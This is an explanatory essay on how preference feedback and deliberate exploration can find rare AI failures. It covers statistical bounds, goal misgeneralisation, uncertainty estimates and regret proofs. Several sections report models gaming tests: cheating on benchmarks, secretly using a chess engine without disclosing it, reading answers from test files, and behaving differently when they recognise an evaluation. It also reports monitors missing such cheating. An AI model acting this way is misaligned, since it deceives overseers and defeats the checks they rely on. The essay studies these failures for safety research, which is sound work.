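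How much selection can help depends on how rare the flaw is. Suppose a model gives a certain bad response once in 1,000 times, and the pool, like Lin and colleagues', has 3,000 responses arranged in 3,000 pairs. The pool then contains about three examples, which appear in six pairs. A random choice of 50 pairs includes at least one of those six about 10 per cent of the time, while a rule that favoured them could include one in nearly every round. If the model gives the response only once in a million times, the pool contains an example about 0.3 per cent of the time, and no rule can select one more often than that.

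The rule also has to select comparisons that expose the flaw, and disagreement within an ensemble can't reveal a mistake that every model makes. Uncertainty sampling can also miss a flaw. In the tomato garden, if the reward function confidently ranked a sprinkler run above a tomato run, uncertainty sampling would skip that pair. If the pool contained both kinds of run, the reward margin rule would choose the pair, because it selects those with the most confident predictions.

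Average win rates can't show whether a method has corrected a rare flaw. A flaw that appears in one of every 1,000 responses changes the win rate by at most 0.1 percentage points, but win rates in most of these experiments varied by one percentage point or more between training runs. Two methods could both have a win rate of 60 per cent even if one had corrected the flaw and the other had never shown it to a rater.

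## Which flaws can ordinary samples of behaviour miss?

Feedback can correct a failure only if the failure appears in a sample and the rater notices it. Some failures are too rare to appear, and some need a situation that never occurs in training. Others can't be detected from what the rater sees, or occur only when nobody is testing the model.

### How much clean samples prove

Suppose a failure occurs in a fraction p of runs. The chance that n independent runs all avoid it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 per cent gives the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate after n clean runs:

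p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives the exact version for small medical trials. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug regulators use the short version to calculate an upper limit on the risk of side effects that no patient in a trial had. In the tomato garden, each round's 361 pairs include only 19 runs of the current policy. A failure absent from all 19 could still occur in up to 15 per cent of runs.

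The same formula gives the number of runs needed to see a failure whose rate is known. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs. At that rate, a 95 per cent chance of seeing the model cheat at least once requires 373 runs. For a failure that occurs once in 100,000 runs, the same chance requires about 300,000. A KL penalty keeps every baseline response possible, but it doesn't make such a rare response easier to find.

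An average can also hide where the failures are. Gray Swan's figure is a mean over 25 scenarios, so the model might cheat a fifth of the time in one scenario and never in the other 24. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test repeats each variant of a scenario five times. Five runs without cheating are compatible with a cheating rate of up to 45 per cent on that variant.

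In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models to measure how much more harmful compliance repeated sampling reveals. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely response, it complied with 1.6 per cent of the requests. Over 10,000 randomly sampled responses to each request, it complied at least once with 74 per cent of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3 to 17.9 per cent.

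The 3/n bound also applies only to the kind of situation the samples came from. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied agents that rarely cheated when they worked alone. After they saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 per cent cheated, so any number of solo runs would have given a misleading estimate for teams. A small change of wording can matter as much. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told GPT-6 Astra that a chess game would measure its ability, and the model secretly used a chess engine in all 20 attempts. When Hoang added a definition of "your own ability", the model used the engine in none of five attempts.

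### Low stakes and high stakes

Whether a rare failure matters depends on how much harm it does before someone can correct it. Paul Christiano's essay *Low stakes alignment* calls a situation low-stakes if any small number of decisions matters very little, so that only average behaviour over a long period counts. In a high-stakes situation, even one error can do too much harm. If a system makes a million decisions a day and fails once in 100,000, it fails ten times a day. If those failures are bad recipes, they are a nuisance that raters can correct, but labelling irreversible disasters quickly doesn't make them acceptable.

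Christiano argues that in low-stakes settings a good objective and constant retraining are enough. Let ρ be the most that one decision can cost, T the number of decisions, and k the delay, in decisions, before a model trained on new data is in use. The aim is to lose no more, compared with a system that always behaves well, than about

ρ · k · √T.

With ρ = 1 and k = 100, the bound allows a loss of 10,000 over the first 10,000 decisions, or 1 per decision, which is no guarantee. Over 100 million decisions, it allows a loss of 1 million, or 0.01 per decision.

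1. Developers train the system on decisions that actually arise, so they needn't predict the difficult ones.
2. The cost of a decision is what the system loses by making it and then behaving well ever after. Added up over all decisions, these costs equal the total shortfall.
3. For *convex* losses, which have no misleading local minima, standard results show that gradient descent keeps such a sum within order √T. When the inputs change, the system does badly for a while and then adapts.

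The argument depends on several assumptions. The system must not be able to corrupt its training or seize resources faster than people can retrain it. The objective must score every decision correctly, although Christiano concedes that the real consequences may take years to appear. For neural networks, whose losses aren't convex, Christiano argues only that a similar bound is plausible. The formal definition also has the system behave randomly some of the time. Christiano includes this so that the value of every output is well defined, but a learner also needs it because it would otherwise get no feedback on behaviour that it undervalues and so avoids. The essay therefore argues that training can do without a search for rare disasters, but some exploration is still needed.

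Christiano also questions whether such settings are safe. Even if every large change takes thousands of small steps, things could still go badly wrong if people understood none of the steps. Low stakes limit the harm from each mistake without helping raters recognise it.

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, challenge the claim that a retrained system adapts. They trained a small language model to imitate a mixture of three policies for answering multiple-choice questions labelled by year. The policies answered questions up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refused later ones. At first the 2024 policy dominated. Training on 2025 questions made the model follow the 2025 policy 81 per cent of the time, and further training on 2026 questions made it follow the 2026 policy 96 per cent of the time. Its accuracy on 2027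 questions stayed at zero, although they differed from the earlier questions only in their year labels.

The researchers built the model to fail in this way. None of its three policies answered 2027 questions, so training had no better policy to select. How much harm such a failure would do depends on how often it happens and how long retraining takes. If behaviour lapsed once a year and retraining took a week, the system would misbehave about 2 per cent of the time. If it treated every new day as different from the days in its training data, retraining would never catch up.

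In high-stakes settings ρ is so large that Christiano's bound gives no useful guarantee, and developers have to find failures before deployment. Ordinary sampling is a poor way to find them. To keep the chance of any failure in a million decisions below 5 per cent, the failure rate has to be below about one in 20 million. Showing this takes nearly 60 million samples without a failure, or about 60 for each decision the system will make.

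### Two goals that agree in training

Even a large number of samples would not expose a flaw that appears only in situations they don't include. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns points for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right of the level, so getting the coin and getting to the right-hand end required the same behaviour. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged obstacles competently but generally ran past the coin to the end. This failure, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal, is called *goal misgeneralisation*.

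An average score can hide the problem, because an agent that ignores the coin often bumps into it. In a later run of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the moved coin in 59 per cent of levels. A comparison agent got it in 55.5 per cent, and the small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

The reward in CoinRun was correct, and the flaw was in the policy. The same ambiguity can cause a flaw in a reward learned from comparisons. If every run comes from a training level, each run can have the same return under a reward for touching the coin as under a reward for reaching the end. Labels comparing these runs then can't distinguish the two rewards, however many there are and however the pairs are chosen.

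A small amount of the right variation makes a large difference. Langosco and colleagues found that goal generalisation improved greatly when 2 per cent of training levels had randomly placed coins. In another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to pursue them anywhere. A program had generated the original training levels with different layouts, but the coin's position, which separated the two goals, never varied. Language models can fail in the same way. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes training in which the correct answer was always option A, and the model learned to choose that position instead of the correct answer.

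Correcting the reward may not remove a goal the agent has already learned. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects of a given shape and colour in small mazes, most in two stages with different target objects. They recorded which of two objects each agent went to in 276 unfamiliar combinations. Features of the first target still attracted the agents after the second stage, even when the second target lacked them. An agent retrained on a repaired reward might likewise keep an old preference that shows only in situations the retraining did not cover. However, mazes with coloured shapes are weak evidence about larger systems.

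### Flaws the judge can't see

The calculation so far applies only if the judge recognises every failure. If the judge catches only a fraction c of them, n apparently clean runs show that the failure rate is below about 3/(cn). A judge who notices one failure in ten therefore needs ten times as many runs for the same bound. No number of runs is enough for a judge who notices none, such as someone who watches the tomato garden through the agent's own sensors.

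Cheating can go unnoticed when only scores are checked, as *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) shows. The study gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks, which a model passes by finding a hidden piece of text. On average the models passed 41.5 per cent of the time, but individual audits of the runs showed that models had sometimes searched the internet for published solutions or read the answer from the test's own files. Without those runs, the success rate was 26.1 per cent. Earlier audits of the same benchmark had found cheating in 0.3 per cent of logs and 3.4 per cent of successful runs. Those audits covered other runs, so models may have cheated less often in them, which would explain part of the difference. Even so, Kouremetis's results suggest that the benchmark's scores need much closer checking.

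In preference learning, a flaw that is present in the samples but hidden from the rater does more harm than one absent from the samples. A rater who sees only whether a run passed will prefer a cheated pass to an honest failure, and the program will raise the reward for whatever the cheating agent did. More labels of this kind strengthen the error. In Hoang's chess games, the model never mentioned the engine in its final output, so a rater who read only that output would have seen 19 wins and a draw.

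Showing the judge more of each run helps but doesn't guarantee detection. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) used a language model to read the complete reasoning and actions of the agents it tested. It checked this monitor against cheating that people had found by hand, but still describes the measured cheating rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases.

### Behaviour that changes under test

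A judge who recognises every failure they see can still misjudge a model that behaves differently in tests than in real work. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks drawn from the company's internal use of its coding agent, Codex. GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If a type of failure never appeared in 54,000 independent tasks, the 95% upper confidence bound on its rate would be about one in 18,000. That bound applies to real work only if the model behaves there as it does in the simulation, and OpenAI's system card for the model lists evaluation awareness, meaning the model's recognition that it is being tested, among the limitations of its alignment tests.

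Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that the outside evaluator Apollo Research found that Astra falsified data much less than Sol did. Astra also identified the situation as a test substantially more often in its written reasoning. The drop could therefore reflect better conduct in general, better conduct in tests, or both.

OpenAI measures this kind of reasoning by having another model read what Astra writes before it answers. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* objects that this method misses cases where Astra recognises a test but doesn't write that down. The post notes that Astra solves tasks with far fewer words of reasoning than Sol, which is consistent with more unwritten reasoning but doesn't establish that any of it is about tests. In a 2026 account of its own adversarial audits, Anthropic chose its main case studies from runs in which the model never wrote that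 it was being tested, but acknowledges that this is far from sufficient to rule out that the model recognised the test.

Feedback given only in tests could even make behaviour worse elsewhere. In another experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues, a model learned to imitate two policies. One answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and the other did the reverse. The researchers then rewarded correct answers on A questions only. Accuracy rose from 40 to 63 per cent on A and fell from 40 per cent to zero on B, although the two sets contained identical questions. If A stood for tests and B for real use, developers who looked only at test results would have seen the improvement and missed the decline. The experiment shows that this can happen, but the labels were explicit and the researchers planted both policies, so it doesn't show that it happens in commercial models.

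### Searching for failures on purpose

Several methods look for failures more efficiently than ordinary sampling does. Angell and colleagues use *importance sampling*. They alter a model's internal activations to make harmful responses common, sample from the altered model, and weight each harmful response by

probability under the original model / probability under the altered model.

Suppose the original model gives a harmful response once in 10,000 times and the altered one gives it half the time. Among 500 samples from the altered model, about 250 are harmful, each with a weight of 1/5,000. The weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 recovers the rate of one in 10,000. In the researchers' tests, this method's estimates matched brute-force ones with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Adding the altered model's responses to comparisons could also let raters judge behaviour that the current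 policy almost never produces.

The method needs examples of the harm in advance and a judge who can recognise it. An estimate for one request is also weak evidence about others, since harmless-looking rewording changed the probabilities by several orders of magnitude. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model instead of the altered one. Their program repeatedly shifts sampling effort towards unfinished responses that look likely to end in the failure.

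When a search finds nothing, the probability estimated from it can be badly wrong. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that programs that search for inputs triggering a given output often find none for the rarest outputs, and then estimate their probability as zero.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead extrapolate from failures that are still unlikely. They measure the probability of a harmful response to each test prompt, however small, and study how the highest probability grows with the number of prompts. If the worst prompt in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴, the exponent has shrunk by a third. They assume that it shrinks by the same proportion with every further tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The worst prompt in 10,000 should then have a probability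 of about 0.2 per cent, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7 per cent.

Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk across 90,000, and 86 per cent of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Each forecast depends on only the ten highest probabilities in the test set, so chance affects it a good deal. Jones and colleagues also assume that test prompts and real prompts come from the same source, so their forecasts don't cover a new kind of prompt, the equivalent of a CoinRun level with the coin in the middle.

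*Adversarial testing*, or red teaming, drops that assumption by having people or programs try to cause failures. In a public contest that Gray Swan held in November 2026, participants made 5.7 million attempts to break the safeguards of 26 models, and 2.8 per cent of the attempts succeeded. The rate ranged from 0.3 per cent for the most resistant model to 11.4 per cent for the least. These are success rates for determined attackers, not failure rates in ordinary use. A low rate may also mean that the attackers missed a weakness. Anthropic similarly warns that differences between models in its audits may partly reflect which version of a scenario the auditors happened to find.

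An automated search can also look for situations that separate two goals. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) considers a mouse that should find cheese in a maze, where the cheese is nearly always in one corner. If the cheese is elsewhere in one maze in 10,000, and returns range from 0 to 1, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.0001 on average. Training that stops within 0.001 of the best possible return may well produce such a mouse. The paper proposes adding an adversary that chooses the mazes in which the mouse falls furthest short of the best possible return. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary chooses mazes with the cheese away from the corner until the mouse learns to follow it.

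The researchers prove that a policy trained to within 0.001 of the best result against an ideal adversary is also within 0.001 of the best return for any mixture of the available mazes. In experiments, practical versions misgeneralised less than ordinary training but still did so in some cases. The method requires access, before deployment, to the situations that reveal the flaw and a correct reward in them, so the guarantee doesn't cover a designer who is still repairing the reward. In the tomato garden, an agent standing on the sprinkler gets the highest possible proxy reward, so an adversary that relied on the proxy would treat that behaviour as flawless.

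## How can one tell from the data that exploration is needed?

A learner's records show which options it has neglected and which features have never varied in its comparisons. These records can show that the learner lacks information, but not always whether that information would change its actions. Greedy-First, a bandit algorithm by Bastani and colleagues, and the full version of the reward repair method by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues both use such records to decide when to explore. Both methods' guarantees assume that rewards are linear in known features, so the guarantees are hard to extend to neural networks.

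### Greedy-First

Bastani and colleagues designed *Greedy-First* for a doctor who doesn't know whether the patients are varied enough for greedy learning to succeed. It has four steps:

1. Act greedily for the first t0 patients.
2. After each later patient, compute a data matrix for each treatment, which is the sum of XXᵀ over the patients who received it. Find the smallest eigenvalue of each matrix.
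3. Stay greedy as long as all these eigenvalues are at least λ0t/4, where t is the number of patients so far.
4. If any of them falls below that level, switch permanently to an algorithm that deliberately assigns some patients to each treatment.

The threshold comes from the proof that greedy learning works with two treatments and covariate diversity. The proof uses diversity only to show that every treatment's smallest eigenvalue grows at least as fast as λ0t/4. Greedy-First checks this growth directly, so it doesn't need to assume diversity or limit the number of treatments. While the check succeeds, the estimates converge and regret grows only as log T. After a switch, the exploring algorithm's guarantee applies, so total regret is O(log T) in either case, including a fixed amount from the first t0 patients.

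A small t0 can cause unnecessary switches. With two treatments and covariate diversity, the probability of ever switching is at most

(2d/c) · exp(−c · t0), where c = λ0/(40 · x_max²).

In the earlier example with age and blood pressure but no intercept, d = 2, λ0 = 1/2 and x_max² = 2, so t0 must be about 1,500 patients to guarantee a probability below 5 per cent.

In practice λ0 is usually unknown. Bastani and colleagues suggest running the greedy learner for t0 patients, finding the smallest eigenvalue m across all treatments, and setting λ0 to m/(2t0). If m is zero, the algorithm switches at once. Otherwise the threshold becomes m · t/(8t0), which reaches m only when t = 8t0. If t0 is 1,000 and no more patients receive the treatment with the smallest eigenvalue, the algorithm doesn't switch until about patient 8,000. At a loss of 0.2 per patient, the total loss by then could be about 1,600.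 A larger t0 reduces false alarms but also delays the switch when exploration is needed.

The simulation results were better than one might expect from these bounds. Bastani and colleagues simulated Greedy-First with and without an intercept. Without one, it never switched, so it matched the greedy learner. With one, it switched in 69 of 1,000 problems in one set and 139 in another. It had the lowest average regret of any algorithm in both sets, because it explored when greedy learning seemed to be failing and avoided the added regret of exploring in the other problems.

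Greedy-First also did well on most of the medical datasets. It stayed greedy on the recordings of brain activity and eye movements, where greedy learning worked. On the fetal heart-rate data, where the greedy learner got stuck, Greedy-First switched to exploring and did best, though only slightly better than an algorithm that explored from the start.

### False alarms about bad options

If one treatment is worse for every patient, Greedy-First is certain to switch to deliberate exploration eventually. Any algorithm with logarithmic regret must give that treatment to fewer and fewer patients, so that treatment's smallest eigenvalue can't keep growing in proportion to t. The eigenvalue also stops growing when the learner has wrongly abandoned a good treatment.

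A related problem arose with the warfarin data. Greedy-First switched to exploration when it detected that too few patients were getting the high dose. It then did worse than the greedy learner because the dataset was too small for exploration to produce a net benefit. Bastani and colleagues suggest that, when the algorithm detects such a shortage, a person decide whether to explore the neglected option or drop it and continue greedily.

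A test can avoid much of this problem by asking whether the learner knows enough to choose well in the case at hand. Tirinzoni, Papini and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Representation Learning in Linear Contextual Bandits with Constant Regret Guarantees*, propose one that uses the ratio

estimated lead of the greedy option / uncertainty about that lead.

The program computes this ratio against each rival option. If the smallest ratio exceeds a threshold, the greedy option is very probably the best, and the program takes it. Otherwise, an exploration algorithm chooses the option. A treatment that is worse for everyone then needs only enough data to rule it out. Because the threshold rises slowly, the treatment may occasionally need to be tried again, but it doesn't need a fixed share of patients.

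The total regret stops growing if the features of the best options, taken over all cases, also vary in every direction. Good choices then provide all the data needed to keep making them. The test also assumes that rewards are exactly linear in the features. With the wrong features, it can succeed even when the greedy option is not the best.

### When a missing weight matters

The same distinction applies to preference comparisons. Suppose a run's true return depends on two features, the numbers of tomatoes watered in the bottom and top halves of the garden. The current policy always waters four in the bottom half and none in the top, written (4, 0), and the baseline always gets (1, 0). Every comparison then has the same feature difference, (3, 0).

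For comparisons, the data matrix is the sum of xxᵀ, where x is the difference in features between two runs. After 100 comparisons it is

| | Bottom half | Top half |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom half | 900 | 0 |
| Top half | 0 | 0 |

Its eigenvalues are 900 and 0. The labels can show that a tomato in the bottom half is worth about 1 point, but the weight w of a tomato in the top half never affects them. Another million comparisons of the same two policies would leave the second eigenvalue at zero.

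Suppose the designer knows only that w is between −1 and 1. The current policy earns 4 whatever w is, so whether this uncertainty matters depends on what else the agent could do.

| Alternative policy | Its return | Better than the current policy if | Could w change the choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 3) | 2 + 3w | w > 2/3 | Yes |
| (1, 2) | 1 + 2w | w > 3/2 | No |
| (3, 0) | 3 | Never | No |

If (2, 3) is possible and the true value of w is 1, the agent could earn 5. With a learned weight of zero it earns only 4, and comparisons with the baseline never correct that weight. If only the other two alternatives are possible, the current policy is best for every allowed value of w, so exploration would waste labels. The zero eigenvalue appears in both situations, so it can't show on its own whether exploration is needed.

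Knowing w could still matter if the designer later reuses the reward in a garden where an agent can water five tomatoes in the top half.

### The exploring version of reward repair

The full version of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' method considers which policies could still be best, as well as what the data leave unknown. It assumes that a run's true return is a weighted sum of known features. When the program knows how actions change the environment, it can compute each policy's average features, φ(π). For two policies π and π′, with x = φ(π) − φ(π′), it measures how much a comparison could reveal by

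f(π, π′) = √(xᵀV⁻¹x),

where V is the data matrix plus a small constant on the diagonal. The value is large when the two policies differ in ways that earlier comparisons did not. *ActiveDPO* uses the same formula to choose among existing responses, but here the program can select a policy that the agent has never followed and run it. In each round the program does the following:

1. It finds the policies that could still be optimal. A policy stays in this set if its estimated return falls short of any other policy's by no more than γ · f, where γ sets the width of the margin of error.
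2. It finds the pair of policies in the set with the largest f.
3. It compares the current policy with the baseline if both are in the set and C₁ times their f exceeds that largest value. Otherwise it compares the pair with the largest f.

The constant C₁ sets how much less informative the usual pair may be than the best available pair. With C₁ = 5, the program keeps the usual pair only if it is more than a fifth as informative as the best one. With C₁ = 1, it always uses the most informative pair. Setting C₁ to zero turns off the check, giving the version of reward repair that never explores.

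In the two-feature example, let the constant on the diagonal be 1, so V has diagonal entries of 901 and 1. Let γ also be 1, and suppose the estimated weights are 1 for the bottom half and 0 for the top half. The program then compares each alternative with the current policy.

| Policy | Estimated shortfall | Margin of error, γ · f | Could still be optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (1, 0) | 3 | 0.1 | No |
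| (2, 3) | 2 | 3.0 | Yes |
| (1, 2) | 3 | 2.0 | No |

The baseline is no longer in the set, so the program compares the current policy with (2, 3), which can reveal the missing weight. If (2, 3) were impossible, only the current policy would remain and there would be nothing useful to explore. An eigenvalue test would indicate that exploration is needed in both cases.

Even if the baseline were still in the set, comparing the current policy with the baseline would give about 1/30 as much information as comparing it with (2, 3). The program would keep the usual pair only if C₁ were greater than about 30.

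### The regret bound

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that with high probability, total regret after T rounds is at most about

C₁ · γ · √(dT),

up to a constant and logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features. Doubling C₁ doubles the bound. The argument has three steps:

1. With high probability, the best policy stays in the set. Its f with either compared policy can't exceed the largest f in the set, which is at most C₁ times the f of the compared pair. The loss in a round is therefore at most about 2C₁γ times the f of the compared pair.
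2. A comparison with a large f adds a lot of information to V, which lowers f for similar comparisons later. The squares of f therefore add up to only about d · log T over all rounds.
3. If the squares have that total, f itself can add up to no more than about √(T · d · log T).

Most of this comes from *Dueling RL* (Pacchiano, Saha and Lee, 2021), which proved regret bounds for learning from preferences between whole runs. Its features can describe a run as a whole, such as whether the agent visited every tomato. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues follow that proof and add the factor C₁ to allow for a less informative pair. The bound therefore limits the added regret from comparing with a baseline but gives no reason to expect the comparison to help. If the program also has to learn how actions change the environment, both papers still prove a √T bound, with extra terms that grow with the numbers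 of states and actions.

Pacchiano and colleagues' definition of regret also favours dropping the baseline, because it averages the shortfalls of the two policies compared in each round. If the baseline is 2 points worse than the best policy, comparing with it adds 1 to regret every round, even when the current policy is optimal. That loss matters if each run treats a patient. In a simulator, a poor baseline run does no harm, so linear regret by this measure needn't mean that the agent has failed to learn.

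### The test on three small problems

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the bound on three random problems, each with six states, three actions and runs of four steps. A policy chose one action for each state, so there were 3⁶ = 729 policies, few enough for the program to check them all.

Each proxy was the true reward plus a bonus for three state-action pairs that a poor policy often visited. The best policies under the three proxies ranked at the 12th, 17th and 19th percentiles of true return, while the baselines ranked at the 40th. The researchers ran the method for 50,000 rounds with C₁ set to 1, 2 and 5, using 20 random seeds for each setting and problem. In all cases, regret grew more slowly than √t over the second half of the run.

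To get this result, they scaled γ down to a thousandth of its theoretical value. The test's constants imply a theoretical γ of about 16,000 by the last round. Even if all 50,000 comparisons had been between the same two policies, the margin of error for that pair would have been about 16,000/√50,000, or more than 70. Returns in these problems can differ by at most 12, so with that γ the program could never have ruled out a policy.

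Much of this excess comes from a constant κ, which accounts for how little information a label gives when one run is much better than the other. κ is one over the slope of the Bradley-Terry curve at the largest return difference the theory covers. In the test this difference was 6, which makes κ about 405. For evenly matched runs, κ would be 4. The formula uses the worst-case κ for every comparison, including those with far more informative labels.

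The researchers chose the smaller width using separate random seeds and without looking at regret. They picked the smallest value that kept the truly optimal policy in the set in at least 99 per cent of rounds. That policy stayed in the set throughout the final runs. But someone repairing an unknown reward can't calibrate the width this way, because doing so requires knowing which policy is optimal. The test also didn't include C₁ = 0, so it doesn't show how much exploration improved on baseline comparisons alone.

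### Why neural networks are harder to test

Enumerating policies soon becomes impossible. A garden with 30 open cells and four possible moves in each has 4³⁰, or about 10¹⁸, policies that depend only on the agent's position. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore set C₁ to zero in their main experiments, and the √T bound doesn't cover that case.

The eigenvalue test has a different problem, which is that for the garden it would always raise an alarm if one zero eigenvalue were enough to trigger it. Each comparison can add at most one new direction to the data matrix, and one round supplies 361 comparisons, while the garden's correction network has more than a million weights. A data matrix over all the weights would therefore have a zero eigenvalue in nearly every direction, though most of these directions may not affect behaviour.

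A common approximation treats the last layer of the network as a linear reward on fixed features. If z is the list of features for a response, the uncertainty about its reward is

√(zᵀH⁻¹z),

where H is a data matrix for those features plus a constant on the diagonal. Ideally, H weights each comparison by the slope of the Bradley-Terry curve at its estimated gap. In the garden example, a gap of 3 points gives a slope of about 0.045, so 100 comparisons would contribute about 41 to H instead of 900. The weights change whenever the reward estimate does, and recomputing them is expensive, so *RewardUQ* (2026) leaves them out in its tests.

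*RewardUQ* compares this last-layer method with three others, using Qwen3 models of various sizes and three preference datasets. Two of the others train ensembles and use the spread of their predictions, and the third randomly switches off parts of one network. The last-layer method did best in most settings but lost to an ensemble on one dataset. It also worked much better when the underlying model had already been trained as a reward model. Gains diminished with model size, which *RewardUQ* suggests may be because larger models are more overconfident.

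The confidence limits were well calibrated for the two models that *RewardUQ* examined in detail, with errors below 0.01. However, this measure penalises limits only when they are too narrow, so a method could score perfectly by always giving very wide limits. Such limits would indicate that exploration was needed everywhere. The study also didn't train policies on these rewards, so it doesn't show whether the estimates would trigger exploration at the right time.

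The training labels can make calibration worse. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) points out that an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model gives a score but no estimate of its uncertainty. Standard training also gives a 51 per cent preference and a 99 per cent preference the same label. The paper recommends recording the judge's confidence in each label and training with a loss that rewards accurate probabilities.

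The spread of scores in an ensemble of reward models can be misleading because comparisons don't determine the reward's overall level. One model could score every response 10 points higher than another and still agree with it on every preference. The spread of their scores would look like uncertainty, although no comparison could reduce it. *RewardUQ* limits this problem by keeping the average predicted reward near zero. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* adds that models may also use different scales, which would account for part of the spread.

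Tirinzoni and colleagues adapt their test to neural networks by using features from the last layer and retraining the network only occasionally. They also train the network to produce features that vary in every direction across the options it chooses, which improved performance on several benchmarks. But the test still depends on adequate features. If the network gives the same features to watering a tomato and standing on the sprinkler, the test cannot tell them apart, however uncertain the weights are.

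Neural networks may also need less deliberate exploration than linear theory suggests. *RIE-Greedy* (2026) studies greedy learners that stop training early, based on how well they predict held-out data. Chance variation in that data affects when training stops, and therefore which option looks best. With two options, this accidental exploration made the greedy learner perform almost as well as Thompson sampling. A test based only on the data matrix would not detect this exploration.

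Uncertainty estimates that are accurate on today's comparisons may become inaccurate as the agent changes. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* warns that repeated training can move a policy towards behaviour for which the estimates are wrong, and recommends checking them separately for different tasks and ranges of scores. Those checks need labelled examples, so if neither the current policy nor the baseline ever enters the top half of the garden, someone has to generate runs there before anyone can check whether the reward model's confidence about them is justified.
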